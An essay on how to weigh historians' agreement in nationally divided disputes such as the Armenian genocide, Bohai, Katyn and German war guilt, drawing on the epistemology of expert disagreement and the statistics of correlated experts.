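One possible meaning of "legally unfounded" is that nobody can win a lawsuit under the 1948 convention over events in 1915. The ICTJ lawyers agree with that claim, because treaties generally don't apply to the past and nothing in this one suggests otherwise. According to *U.N. Genocide Convention Applies to Armenian Genocide* (2003), from the Armenian-American advocacy group ANCA, the jurist Alfred de Zayas disagrees, arguing that the convention can apply to earlier events because it only declared law that already existed. People who agree that the events of 1915 were genocide can therefore disagree about whether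 anyone is legally liable for them.

If "legally unfounded" means that the word "genocide" cannot describe anything before 1948, the treaty's own text contradicts it. Its preamble refers to genocide "at all periods of history", and Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word during the Second World War, applied it to the destruction of Carthage in 146 BC. *Questions & Answers* also says that only a competent court can establish genocide, and that the Nuremberg trials did so for the Holocaust. But the main Nuremberg tribunal convicted no one of genocide. It convicted defendants of war crimes and crimes against humanity, among other charges. A court is needed to convict a person of a crime, but historians routinely describe killings as murders without a verdict.

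The ministry objects that remembering the Armenians as victims of genocide is selective, because more Turks than Armenians died in those years. Suny estimates that 18 percent of Anatolia's Muslims died in the war, and that by its end about 90 percent of the Armenians had died or been deported, exiled or forcibly converted. The ministry's comparison of total deaths and Suny's comparison of proportions can both be correct, and which of them should shape a memorial is a question of values. Whether parliaments should vote on history or pass memory laws about it is also a question of values.

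### Whose history is Balhae?

Labels account for much more of the dispute over Bohai (Balhae) than of the previous one, though the two look similar at first. The question "Whose history does it belong to?" breaks down roughly as follows.

Historians agree that the Tang court gave Bohai's founder an official title in 713. Whether Tang officials governed Bohai is also a question of fact, and most of the evidence suggests they did not. Bohai had a separate foreign policy, and Chinese sources record that its students took a category of the imperial examinations meant for foreigners. Whether the founders were Mohe or people of Goguryeo is a factual question too, but the texts conflict and historians may never settle it. A model should report that question as unresolved rather than as a matter of opinion.

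Whether Bohai was a "local polity" of the Tang depends on the criteria for being one. One way to test a criterion is to apply it to undisputed cases. If accepting a title from a Chinese emperor made a state Chinese, Silla would have been Chinese, and so would the later Korean kingdoms of Goryeo and Joseon, which Chinese historians do not claim. The Korean emphasis on the rulers' ancestry has the same problem. If ancestry decided the matter, the Qing dynasty, whose emperors were Manchus, would not belong to Chinese history, and England under its Norman kings would belong to French history.

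People in the region had their own category, "Bohai", which corresponds to no modern state. Jesse Sloane's *Mapping a Stateless Nation* shows that the name remained in use for part of northern China's population until the fourteenth century, long after the Bohai kingdom fell.

The related dispute over Goguryeo shows that evidence can still prove a label false. In History News Network's *The War of Words Between South Korea and China*, the American historian Mark Byington describes how Goguryeo's early leaders, from 75 BC to about AD 106, registered their people with a Chinese military prefecture, paid it taxes and sometimes supplied labour. Then they forced the prefecture out. Later kings accepted Chinese titles in exchange for trade but fought Chinese states more often than they allied with them, and no emperor could control them. So Goguryeo's leaders were once clients of the Han dynasty,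 but the later kingdom was not a regional branch of Chinese government. Byington calls the Chinese case "historically indefensible", basing this judgment on China's own dynastic histories.

Byington also traces where the label came from. In the late 1930s the Chinese historian Jin Yufu sorted the peoples of Manchuria into three lines of descent, one of which built Goguryeo and became the modern Koreans. In 1993, after a North Korean historian challenged the Chinese view at a conference, the Chinese scholar Sun Jinji dropped the link to modern Koreans without explaining why. In Byington's account, no discovery prompted the change. He attributes the Chinese position mainly to a wish to portray all the territory within China's current borders as historically Chinese, and thinks most Koreans are wrong to see it as preparation for aggression. This is one historian's reading of motives, and it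 is less secure than his account of the taxes and wars.

In *Discourses of Altaic and Suvarṇabhūmic connectivity with Korea*, Logie (2026) describes Korean archaeology as having worked under "ethnonationalist paradigms", but credits a few leading Korean scholars with now stressing the diversity of early Korea.

For Bohai, a model can state the titles, the examinations and the foreign policy as fact, and say that the founders' origin is unknown. It can explain that "Korean" and "Chinese" are national categories that historians have projected onto the past, and say which criterion each side uses. Neither label becomes correct because more historians use it, and eighth-century history does not settle where a border should run today.

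### Two ways to get this wrong

A model can mistake a factual denial for a difference of perspective. The sentence "Turks and Armenians have different perspectives on 1915" sounds fair, and it is true of the label, the blame and the grief. It creates false balance when the question is whether anyone set out to destroy the Armenians, because it presents a well-supported finding and a poorly supported denial as equals. Official language can encourage this mistake. *Questions & Answers* speaks of "a conflict of memories" between two nations, but its estimate of 300,000 deaths is a calculation that readers can check. An answer that repeats the phrase about memories takes a side on the facts without saying so.

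The opposite error is to treat a choice of label as a discovery. If a chatbot tells a student that "research has shown Balhae was Korean", the student will imagine an inscription or a DNA result, when in fact historians adopted a category. Western scholars make this mistake too. In 2000, 126 Holocaust scholars signed a statement that called the Armenian genocide "an incontestable historical fact". The killings and the intent are historical facts. The conclusion that they amount to genocide follows from those facts plus a definition, so a reader who wants to check it has to look at both.

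Governments' announcements can cause the same confusion. In 2008 a British minister told the House of Lords that the evidence was not "sufficiently unequivocal" to categorise the massacres as genocide, and in 2026 Israel's government took the contrary view. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regarding the Decision by the Israeli Government Concerning the Events of 1915* (2026) called Israel's decision political, and it is reasonable to suspect the same of any of the three governments' positions. None of them had found new evidence. A model that counts recognitions by states as evidence about 1915 is treating diplomatic decisions as historical findings.

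### Can facts and labels be separated at all?

Many historians and philosophers would object that facts, labels and values can't be sorted this neatly. Even describing the facts means choosing a label. "Deportation" and "relocation" describe the same columns of people, and *Questions & Answers* insists on the second partly because it sounds less like a crime. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that a word such as "cruel" describes and condemns at once, and that nobody can separate the description from the condemnation. Concepts also direct research. Suny writes in The Daily Beast that the public may value "genocide" as a condemnation, but that historians need it to help explain events: it distinguishes the destruction of a people from famines and purges with other causes, and leads researchers to ask when and why such destruction happens.

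Intent is the hardest case. The ICTJ lawyers noted that international tribunals had not settled whether a perpetrator must want the group's destruction or only know that it will follow. Until someone chooses between these standards, "was there intent?" has no fixed meaning, so this supposedly factual item on the list is partly a legal question.

Separating facts from labels and values only has to work for the dispute at hand, so it doesn't require a general theory of facts and values. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers proposed forbidding the contested word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about the subject. Without the word "genocide", Akçam and the Turkish foreign ministry would still disagree about whether the ruling party decided in early 1915 to annihilate the Armenians, so their dispute is largely factual. Without the words "Korean" and "Chinese", historians of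 Bohai would still argue about the founders' ancestry, but much of the rest of their quarrel would disappear.

The test also helps with intent. A model can drop the word and ask separately whether perpetrators knew that the deportations would destroy the Armenians of eastern Anatolia and whether that was their aim. Evidence bears on both questions. The lawyers did much the same when they concluded that at least some perpetrators "knew" or "acted purposively", so they could reach a finding without deciding which standard the law requires. A model can usually replace "deportation" and "relocation" with a longer description, such as "the government forced people from their homes and marched them towards Syria".

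The objection is still partly right, because whoever writes the list decides what goes on it. A list that opens with the Armenian uprising at Van in April 1915 gives a different impression from one that opens with the massacres of Armenians in the 1890s. A model can reduce this problem by including the claims that each side's historians consider essential and judging them all by the same standard. It still has to decide when to stop adding claims, and no definition of "fact" can settle that.

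## Judging how much a national community's agreement is worth

Even after a model has separated facts from labels, two countries' historians may still contradict each other on the facts, as those of Countries A and B do in the invented case. Agreement among specialists is usually good evidence. But it can come from a shared textbook, a shared employer or a criminal law as well as from documents, and counting the specialists who agree doesn't show which.

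Philosophers have studied a smaller version of the problem, in which a layperson hears two experts contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether the layperson can have good reason to trust one of them more without first becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
2. whether other experts agree;
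3. what other experts think of the two, including the degrees and posts they have given them;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Unlike most laypeople, a model may have read more about Bohai than most historians have, but it cannot excavate a tomb, and its reading may be one-sided. So it needs evidence about the historians as well as about the eighth century.

### The five sources in a national split

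Goldman thinks a layperson learns little from the content of experts' arguments, because only specialists can check most of the premises. The course of a debate is easier to judge. If one expert rebuts every argument the other offers, and the other never rebuts hers, she probably knows more. Speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can have both. When experts split by nationality, the two sides often don't debate, because each writes in its own language for colleagues at home. A Chinese historian who never answers a Korean argument about Bohai may have no answer, or may never have seen the argument. A model can make up for the missing debate by taking each side's best argument and searching the other side's publications for a reply.

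Degrees and academic posts are less informative than usual when experts divide by nationality. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since professors certify students who have mastered the methods and facts the professors consider basic. If those professors are all on one side of a national split, their certification shows that a historian can read the sources, but it is little evidence that he is right about the disputed claim. Respect from experts in the other country is better evidence. For example, a Korean archaeologist has no patriotic reason to rely on a Chinese colleague's dating of a tomb.

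To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, compared with only 5 percent for reports funded by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, because a layperson who seeks a second opinion within the field meets the same bias again. National feeling can be a bias of this kind. Usually both countries have an interest in the answer, so an AI model has to assess how strongly each country's interest affects what its historians write.

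Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, nobody without training could have checked a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there that day can. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. Historians rarely make predictions, but governments sometimes open archives, and anyone who can read the documents can then check historians' earlier claims against them. Few disputes end this way, and a national community's good record on one subject may not carry over to another where its country has more at stake.

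### When more supporters add nothing

Agreement is the source of evidence that matters most in a headcount, and the one Goldman examines most carefully. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, even though each follower is as reliable as he is.

The same reasoning applies to historians. Suppose a historian, Xu, has an 80 percent chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. She is twice as likely to accept the claim if it is true, so her acceptance has a likelihood ratio of two. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly testimony supports a claim. Now add Yang, who accepts whatever Xu accepts. The chance that both accept the claim is still 80 percent if it is true and 40 percent if it is false, so the ratio is still two.

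This can happen even if Yang doesn't always agree with Xu. If he follows her half the time, whether she is right or wrong, the chances fall to 40 and 20 percent and the ratio doesn't change. His agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with Xu when she is right. If he agrees 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 45 percent when it is false, the chances are 72 and 18 percent, and the ratio rises to four.

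So historians can be independent without working alone. On Goldman's account, Yang's agreement with Xu is independent if he studies the evidence without relying on her, or if he hears her reasons, looks for objections she missed, and agrees only after answering them. A model also has to account for whether Yang could have published any disagreement, because it has access only to what historians publish, which may differ from what they believe.

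Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He would not advise a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), objects that people's agreement with an expert can be good evidence even when they are only following her. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of this debate, Alves and Posselt describe one of his examples, a weather forecaster whom sensible people trust because they know her record. These people may forecast badly themselves and still judge forecasters well. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate change, because even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues, they would know which ones deserve trust.

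The two positions are closer than they look, because people who choose well whom to follow are more likely to follow someone who is right, which is what Goldman requires. The disagreement matters most where followers had no choice. If 150 of Country B's historians defer to five specialists on Bohai after comparing them with rivals, their deference is some evidence that the five are right. It adds very little if the education ministry chose the five and nobody can get a post while contradicting them.

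Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, makes a related point, which Barnett illustrates in *Belief Dependence* with students taking a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. Chad's answer adds some support to Beth's if he first checked her working or made sure that she was good at logic, but none if he copied blindly. Lackey says blind copying adds no support because it is an irrational way to form a belief, so she denies that we need a separate rule for discounting dependent opinions.

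Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by how the bird struts. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a passing chicken female and the others all judge it male. An onlooker should still think male and female are about equally likely, because the others were bound to agree with one another. On Barnett's view, agreement that an onlooker could have predicted with certainty counts as one opinion.

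Honest historians can agree because they were trained in the same method. Suppose every university in Country B teaches that a ruler who accepts a title from an emperor becomes the emperor's subject. Its graduates may all read the chronicles carefully, think for themselves and reach the same conclusion about Bohai, but their agreement reflects a single method. An AI model should therefore consider how historians argue as well as how many agree. Three who reach a conclusion from tomb inscriptions, tax records and a foreign envoy's diary support it better than thirty who all cite the same passage.

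### Would you believe it if you had trained elsewhere?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is not a reason to think the distinction is sound.

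A historian of Bohai who trained in Seoul may realize that she would probably hold the opposite view if she had trained in Changchun. It is less clear whether this should make her doubt her view. Almost every belief depends partly on where someone grew up, including the belief that the Earth goes round the Sun, so if that were enough reason for doubt, she would have to doubt almost everything she believes.

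Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, uses a thought experiment to separate harmful influences on belief from harmless ones. You read some data about pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden cues that pushed them towards this conclusion, and that they can't reveal which half you were in. You cannot reasonably conclude that you were in the half that saw no cues because pet therapy does work, since that relies on the belief in question. The experimenter doesn't need to worry, because she has no particular reason to think that anyone has manipulated her.

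Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter demand that people first prove their own reliability on independent grounds. She explains that the philosopher Roger White is suspicious of that demand because it leads to doubt about everything.

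White's *You just believe that because* (2010) raises a different challenge. On Vavova's reading, White thinks the worry about upbringing is really a worry about disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because clever people at Harvard disagreed with him, and the influence of his graduate school gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but people who found out would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Her reply implies that a country without a single dissenter can have a bigger problem than a divided one.

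How the principle applies to Bohai depends on the quality and freedom of historians' training. If training in Seoul and Changchun is equally good and equally free, a historian from either place should become less confident, because at least one of the two schools is producing errors and she has no independent reason to think it is the other one. If only one country punishes dissent, historians there have more reason to doubt what they learned, and the others can keep more of their confidence. No historian may argue that her school must be good because it taught her the truth about Bohai, and neither may a model make this argument for one side when it notices that most of its training text came from there.

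### What to check

So the useful evidence is about the conditions each community works in, and someone with no opinion on the dispute should be able to collect it. At least six conditions are worth checking.

The plainest test of a national community's agreement is whether its historians risk punishment for disagreeing. Some countries have memory laws, which require or forbid certain statements about the past. In 2014 Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War, and prosecutors and judges decide what is false. Turkey's Article 301 makes it a crime to insult the Turkish nation. Taner Akçam, a Turkish historian of the Armenian genocide, faced criminal complaints under it, and in 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the article violated his freedom of expression. In 2018 Poland introduced prison terms of up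 to three years for attributing Nazi crimes to the Polish nation. The law exempted scholarship, and Poland removed the criminal penalties within months.

A memory law doesn't show that the protected claim is false. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, so German historians' agreement that the Holocaust happened would, on its own, be weaker evidence than their numbers suggest. But historians in the United States, which has no such law, agree just as firmly, based on the same mass of documents and testimony. It is often quickest to judge how much experts' agreement depends on a law by comparing them with experts who don't live under it.

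Governments also set up commissions to write history or defend an account of it. From 2009 to 2012 Russia had a presidential commission to counter the falsification of history "to the detriment of Russia's interests". The name suggests that falsifications that helped Russia were outside its remit. A commission deserves more trust if it publishes the documents it used and its members' dissents.

Access to archives can make a national community's agreement worth more or less. If only that country's historians can read a set of records, they may know things that nobody else does. But if a ministry decides who gets access, it can favour people whose conclusions it likes and hold back files. An AI model should check whether anyone from another country has read the same records.

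Funding is harder to judge, because states pay for most historical research everywhere. It matters more whether the payer has a preferred answer and can withdraw the money. Holger Herwig's *Clio Deceived* (1987) describes how the German foreign ministry ran a War Guilt Section after the First World War, which supported writers at home and abroad who disputed Germany's responsibility for the war. The jurist Hermann Kantorowicz wrote a report for a parliamentary committee and reached a conclusion the ministry disliked. The report stayed unpublished until 1967.

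A model should also look for dissenters and check what happened to them. Some disagreement is normal on a difficult question. If a country's historians publish none, either the evidence is overwhelming, in which case outsiders should be able to see that, or something is keeping dissenters quiet. If dissenters exist and keep their jobs, the majority's agreement is worth more, because its members could have dissented too.

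Historians who emigrate can be compared with colleagues who had the same training but still face pressure at home. But people who leave were often dissenters already, and some views are favored in their new country too. The Soviet historian Alexander Nekrich lost his party membership in 1967 over a book about Stalin's failure to prepare for the German invasion. While still in Moscow, he wrote another about the peoples Stalin deported, which came out only in the West after he emigrated, so leaving let him publish views he already held.

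Finally, outside experts are most useful when they can read the sources in the original language and come from several countries with different alliances. If they all learned the subject from one side's translations, their agreement adds little or nothing to that side's evidence, like the agreement of the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

### Katyn before and after 1990

In the spring of 1940 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, shot almost 22,000 Polish prisoners in the Katyn forest near Smolensk and elsewhere. German forces occupied the area the next year and announced in April 1943 that they had found the Katyn graves. In January 1944 a Soviet commission under the surgeon Nikolai Burdenko reported that the Germans had shot the prisoners in the autumn of 1941. For the next 45 years, Soviet historians who wrote about Katyn at all repeated this claim.

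In March 1990 *Moscow News* published the findings of Natalia Lebedeva, a Soviet historian who had traced the prisoners through NKVD transport and camp records. On April 13 the Soviet government admitted that the NKVD had killed them. In 1992 Russia released the Politburo's order of March 5, 1940, which Anna Cienciala, Lebedeva and Wojciech Materski include in their document collection *Katyn: A Crime Without Punishment* (2007). Some Russian politicians and popular writers still blame the Germans, but specialists in Russia and Poland agree that the NKVD was responsible.

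Before 1990, the agreement of Soviet historians was almost worthless as evidence. They would have published the same conclusion whether or not the Germans were guilty, so the likelihood ratio was about one, and the agreement of another hundred Soviet historians would have added almost nothing.

The change of 1990 is a flawed test of the effect of pressure, though, because censorship eased and the archives opened at nearly the same time. It is impossible to tell how many historians had known the truth and kept quiet, and how many had believed the Burdenko report because they had never seen anything else.

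In 1943 Germany brought twelve forensic experts from twelve countries to Katyn, and they signed a report that dated the deaths to the spring of 1940, when the Soviets held the area. After the war, Marko Markov in Bulgaria and František Hájek in Czechoslovakia withdrew their findings, while François Naville in Switzerland, Vincenzo Palmieri in Italy and Helge Tramsen in Denmark stood by theirs. All five had seen the same graves, and no new evidence pointed to the Germans, but only the two who recanted lived within the Soviet sphere.

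The panel also shows the risk of discounting too much. Germany had organised it for propaganda, and every member except Naville came from a country that Germany occupied or fought alongside. Someone who dismissed the report on those grounds alone would have rejected a correct finding. The panel's lack of independence was a reason to look for other evidence, such as the dates on the letters and newspapers in the victims' pockets, which also pointed to the spring of 1940.

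### Fritz Fischer and 1914

After 1945 most West German historians held that the great powers had slid into the First World War together. In 1961 Fritz Fischer, a professor in Hamburg, published *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (*Germany's Aims in the First World War*). He used government files to argue that Germany's leaders had accepted the risk of a general war in July 1914, bore a large share of the responsibility for it, and soon had extensive plans for annexation.

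This was a statement against interest, a finding that the expert's own country would not welcome. Such findings deserve extra weight for the same reason that Soviet agreement on Katyn deserves so little. A German historian in 1961 had much to lose by blaming Germany, so he was unlikely to do it unless the files had convinced him. The same book by a French historian, with the same footnotes, would have been weaker evidence for a reader who could not check them.

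Gerhard Ritter and other senior historians attacked Fischer, and in 1964 the West German foreign ministry withdrew the money for his lecture tour of the United States, so American scholars raised it instead. But Fischer kept his chair, published a second large book, and trained students who carried on the argument. Younger West German historians could side with him and still have careers, and many did, so their later agreement is worth more than their teachers' earlier agreement.

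A statement against interest can still be wrong. Historians accept much of what Fischer found about German risk-taking and war aims, but most reject his later suggestion that German leaders had been planning the war since 1912. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark, an Australian historian at Cambridge, spreads responsibility across several governments. Working out whose interest a statement goes against also takes care. East Germany's government welcomed the claim that German industrialists and generals had wanted conquest, so an East German historian who made it took no risk. Even in a free country, a historian may gain fame or political allies by accusing that country. Findings deserve extra weight only when the author had something to lose by publishing them, and only on the point that carried that risk.

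### Countries whose trials nearly always succeed

National patterns also occur in medicine, where researchers can measure them. In *Do certain countries produce only positive results?* (1998), Vickers, Goyal and colleagues examined abstracts of controlled trials in Medline, a database of medical research, from 1966 to mid-1995. Of the 252 acupuncture trials they first collected, every one from China, Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan favoured acupuncture, as did ten of the eleven from Russia or the Soviet Union.

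Acupuncture might be a special case, since Chinese practitioners could be better at it. So Vickers and colleagues ran a second study of 405 trials of other treatments, comparing four countries with England.

| Where the trial appeared | Trials that found the tested treatment better |
|---|---|
| England | 75% |
| Japan | 89% |
| Taiwan | 95% |
| Russia or the Soviet Union | 97% |
| China | 99% |

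If 99 percent of a country's trials succeed, a success there is weak evidence that the treatment works, because an ineffective one would probably have succeeded too. Vickers and colleagues suggest that journals or researchers may have left negative results unpublished. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, if everyone shared the habit. England's success rate of three in four is also suspiciously high for treatments that doctors are testing because they don't know whether they work.

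Later work on acupuncture found that part of the pattern persists in better-designed trials. *The relationship of publication language, study population, risk of bias* (2023) compared trials in Chinese populations with trials in other populations. Among trials with sound randomisation, acupuncture had much larger effects in Chinese populations. The ratio between the two groups' odds ratios was 0.23, where 1 would mean no difference. But this estimate rests on 13 Chinese trials and 8 others, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.65. Among trials that properly concealed the allocation of patients, the difference could have been due to chance.

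Researchers tend to explain the gap in ways that suit their side. Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis and Thoughts about the Negative Results of International Clinical Trials*, looked for faults of method and technique in negative acupuncture trials from outside China. Jackson (2015), writing from London in *Comment on “Analysis and Thoughts about the Negative Results”*, asked whether bias was endemic in the Chinese trials. A trial could help to settle this if Chinese practitioners treated patients under a protocol that both sides had approved, with a sham treatment for comparison and a public commitment to publish the result.

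A national community's record of reporting negative results can change, as Japan's did. Vickers and colleagues found no negative acupuncture trials from Japan up to 1995. According to *Trends and quality of randomized controlled trials on acupuncture conducted in Japan* (2023), 20 percent of comparisons in Japanese trials were negative in the 2000s and 31 percent in the 2010s. Acupuncturists were first authors on all seven negative trials in the 2000s and nine of the eleven in the 2010s. They published these results against their profession's interest, so a positive result from Japan now deserves more trust than it did in 1995. Any discount applied to a country's results should therefore specify the period it covers.

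### The same checks on Western experts

Most of the examples so far cast doubt on agreement among Russian, Chinese or Turkish experts, and a model trained largely on English text will easily produce such examples. The checks are of little use unless they can also lower the weight the model gives to agreement among British, French or American experts.

The Katyn massacre was also awkward for Moscow's wartime allies. In May 1943 Owen O'Malley, the British ambassador to the Polish government in exile, sent London a report that pointed strongly to Soviet guilt. The British government kept the report secret and for decades declined to say in public who was responsible, so a reader of official British statements in 1970 would have thought the question was open.

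Archive access has been a problem in Britain too. In *Imperial Reckoning* (2005), the American historian Caroline Elkins described systematic violence in the camps where Britain held Kenyans during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s. Several reviewers, many of them British, said that she relied too heavily on survivors' memories. In 2011, during a lawsuit by former detainees, the British government admitted that it held thousands of secret files from its former colonies. The files contained extensive evidence that abuse took place and that senior officials knew about it. Her estimates of the death toll are still disputed, but her critics had judged the rest of her account without access to an important part of the record.

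France has memory laws, and its courts have applied rules on speech to foreign scholars. In 1995 a Paris court ordered the historian Bernard Lewis to pay one franc in damages for remarks in *Le Monde* that cast doubt on the Armenian genocide. The evidence for that genocide is strong, but the ruling is still a reason to prefer the agreement of historians who work outside France. In the United States that same year, political pressure led the Smithsonian to cancel an exhibition that would have set out historians' disagreements about the bombing of Hiroshima. American historians remained free to publish on the subject, and did, so the pressure distorted what museum visitors saw more than it did the scholarship.

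The evidence that scientists in rich countries show a version of the pattern Vickers found is much weaker than the evidence on China. Daniele Fanelli and John Ioannidis, in *US studies may overestimate effect sizes in softer research* (2013), reported that behavioural studies from the United States were more likely than others to err in the direction the researchers had predicted. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2014 and did not find the effect with standard methods. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the two bodies of evidence as equal, and applying the same checks to every national community can lead to different discounts.

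The table sets the six checks side by side for three communities.

| Check | Soviet historians on Katyn, 1980 | West German historians on 1914, early 1960s | British historians on the Kenyan camps, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Loss of career, possibly prison | None in law; hostility from senior colleagues | None in law |
| Archives | Closed | Largely open | Open in part; thousands of files hidden |
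| Funding | The state controlled all of it | Secure posts, but the ministry could stop travel money | Universities largely free of ministers' control |
| Dissenters | None in print at home | Fischer and his students, who kept working | Several, who kept their posts |
| Émigrés | Could publish what they could not at home | Divided: Fritz Stern defended Fischer, Hans Rothfels opposed him | Not informative; few had to leave |
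| Outside experts | Mostly blamed the NKVD | Many already gave Germany a large share of the blame | Elkins, whom the files later supported on abuse |

Soviet agreement failed nearly every check and deserved almost no weight. The West German majority deserved some weight, but less than its size suggested, because outsiders disagreed with it and its critics had only begun to publish. British historians were free to say what they thought, but nobody had shown them the files, so a model should have trusted their honesty and still kept the question open.

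### Does this silence the people who know most?

The people with the strongest national interest in a subject are often the ones who can read the sources. If a model discounts Koreans and Chinese on Bohai, Turks and Armenians on 1915, and Poles and Russians on Katyn, it may end up deferring to outsiders who rely on translations. Scholars in poorer or less free countries would also lose influence because of governments they didn't choose. And a model that trusts only disinterested experts may have nobody to defer to. Guerrero suggests in *Living with Ignorance* that all the experts may have biases or interests of their own, and that this may well be our usual situation.

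Accusations of bias can also be abused. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, observes that people often dismiss what others report by calling them biased, and asks how often this justifies keeping one's own view. A model could do the same on a large scale, attributing a political motive to every conclusion that is unfamiliar because of its training data.

Much of the objection disappears if a model discounts the agreement but keeps the evidence. When North Korean archaeologists publish the plan of a Bohai tomb, anyone can use it, and the plan is no less accurate because they aren't free to say whose tomb it was. The accuracy of a Turkish historian's transcription of an Ottoman telegram depends on his skill at reading the script. The model should give less weight only to the inference from "they all conclude this" to "it is probably true", and only for claims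 that the pressure affects. On the date of a coin or the reading of a damaged character, it should normally still defer fully to local specialists over the professor in Ohio.

The checks also give more weight to some people inside the community. Suppose Country B has a law against accepting the disputed claim. The fact that 180 of its historians reject the claim is then little evidence against it. The 20 who accept it know the languages, have access to the archives, and are taking a risk, so their judgment may be the best evidence in the whole dispute. A model would overlook them if it followed only outside experts or sided with the majority of their colleagues.

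Some of the 180 have studied the question for decades, reject the claim for excellent reasons, and would say the same under any government. Because of the law, outsiders can't tell them apart from the rest, so they get less credit than they deserve. A model can reduce this unfairness by reading their arguments, since an argument can be good even if its author wasn't free to disagree.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and argues for giving up Goldman's problem. It agrees that laypeople do badly when they try to settle the issue themselves, because experts are much better trained, but doubts that assessing the experts reliably helps. That is probably right about many national disputes, where all six checks will show that neither side's agreement is worth much. A model should then report low confidence. But Katyn shows that the pessimism can go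 too far. Someone in 1980 who knew no Polish or Russian and had never seen a document from the graves could still have found out that Soviet historians were not free to blame the NKVD, that two of the twelve forensic experts had changed their minds, and where those two lived.

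## Combining divided opinions with numbers

A model may know that Country B punishes dissent and that the outside experts are free to publish, and still not know how to combine their opinions. Deciding to give B's historians "less weight" isn't enough. If each of 200 historians counts as half a person, they still outnumber 20 outsiders five to one, although their agreement may be weaker evidence than the outsiders'. A model can calculate how much a given degree of dependence among the historians changes the value of their agreement, and the change is large, though the calculation can't establish what happened in the eighth century.

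### What a crowd of similar experts is worth

Suppose that n historians each estimate the year a Bohai tomb was built. Each estimate is the true year plus an error. The errors are zero on average, and each has variance (average squared size) σ². Any two historians' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if knowing one error doesn't help predict the other and 1 if the two are always identical.

The variance of the historians' average estimate has n terms for their separate errors and n(n − 1) terms for the ways in which pairs of them err together:

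variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If m historians were fully independent, the terms for pairs would disappear and the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

This result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). At ρ = 0.5, 200 historians are worth 200/100.5, or about 2 independent historians. At ρ = 0.1, 20 historians are worth 20/2.9, or about 7. If a single historian is typically off by 20 years, the average of the 200 is typically off by 14 years and the average of the 20 by less than 8. Adding people to the larger group hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 when ρ = 0.5.

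Correlations this high are common. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists studies in which forecasts correlated at 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff predicting its advertising sales and at up to 0.97 among sports forecasters. Those figures overstate the problem, since good forecasters also agree because they are right. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) instead compares where the true values fell within each expert's range of estimates, and reports an average correlation of 0.39 across 40 panels. At that level, a panel of any size is worth at most 2.6 independent experts.

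The formula does not account for bias that all the experts share. If all the historians learned from a handbook that dates this type of tomb 30 years too late, averaging removes their individual errors but not the 30-year error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works through a related case, a panel of twelve judges trained so alike that their lasting biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging cuts the random variation in their judgments to 0.29 of one judge's, but it reduces bias only as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would. The panel therefore looks much more reliable than one judge even though it is almost as biased.

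The formula also suggests how to treat experts who form separate camps. According to *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021), the best way to combine independent clusters of experts is to average within each cluster and then take a weighted average of those averages. In the invented national split, A has 100 historians and B has 200. If ρ is 0.5 within each country, A's historians count as 1.98 independent historians and B's as 1.99, so B gains almost nothing from having twice as many.

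### Condorcet's theorem and the worldwide majority

The mathematical case for following the majority goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 65 percent of the time in a group of three and 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

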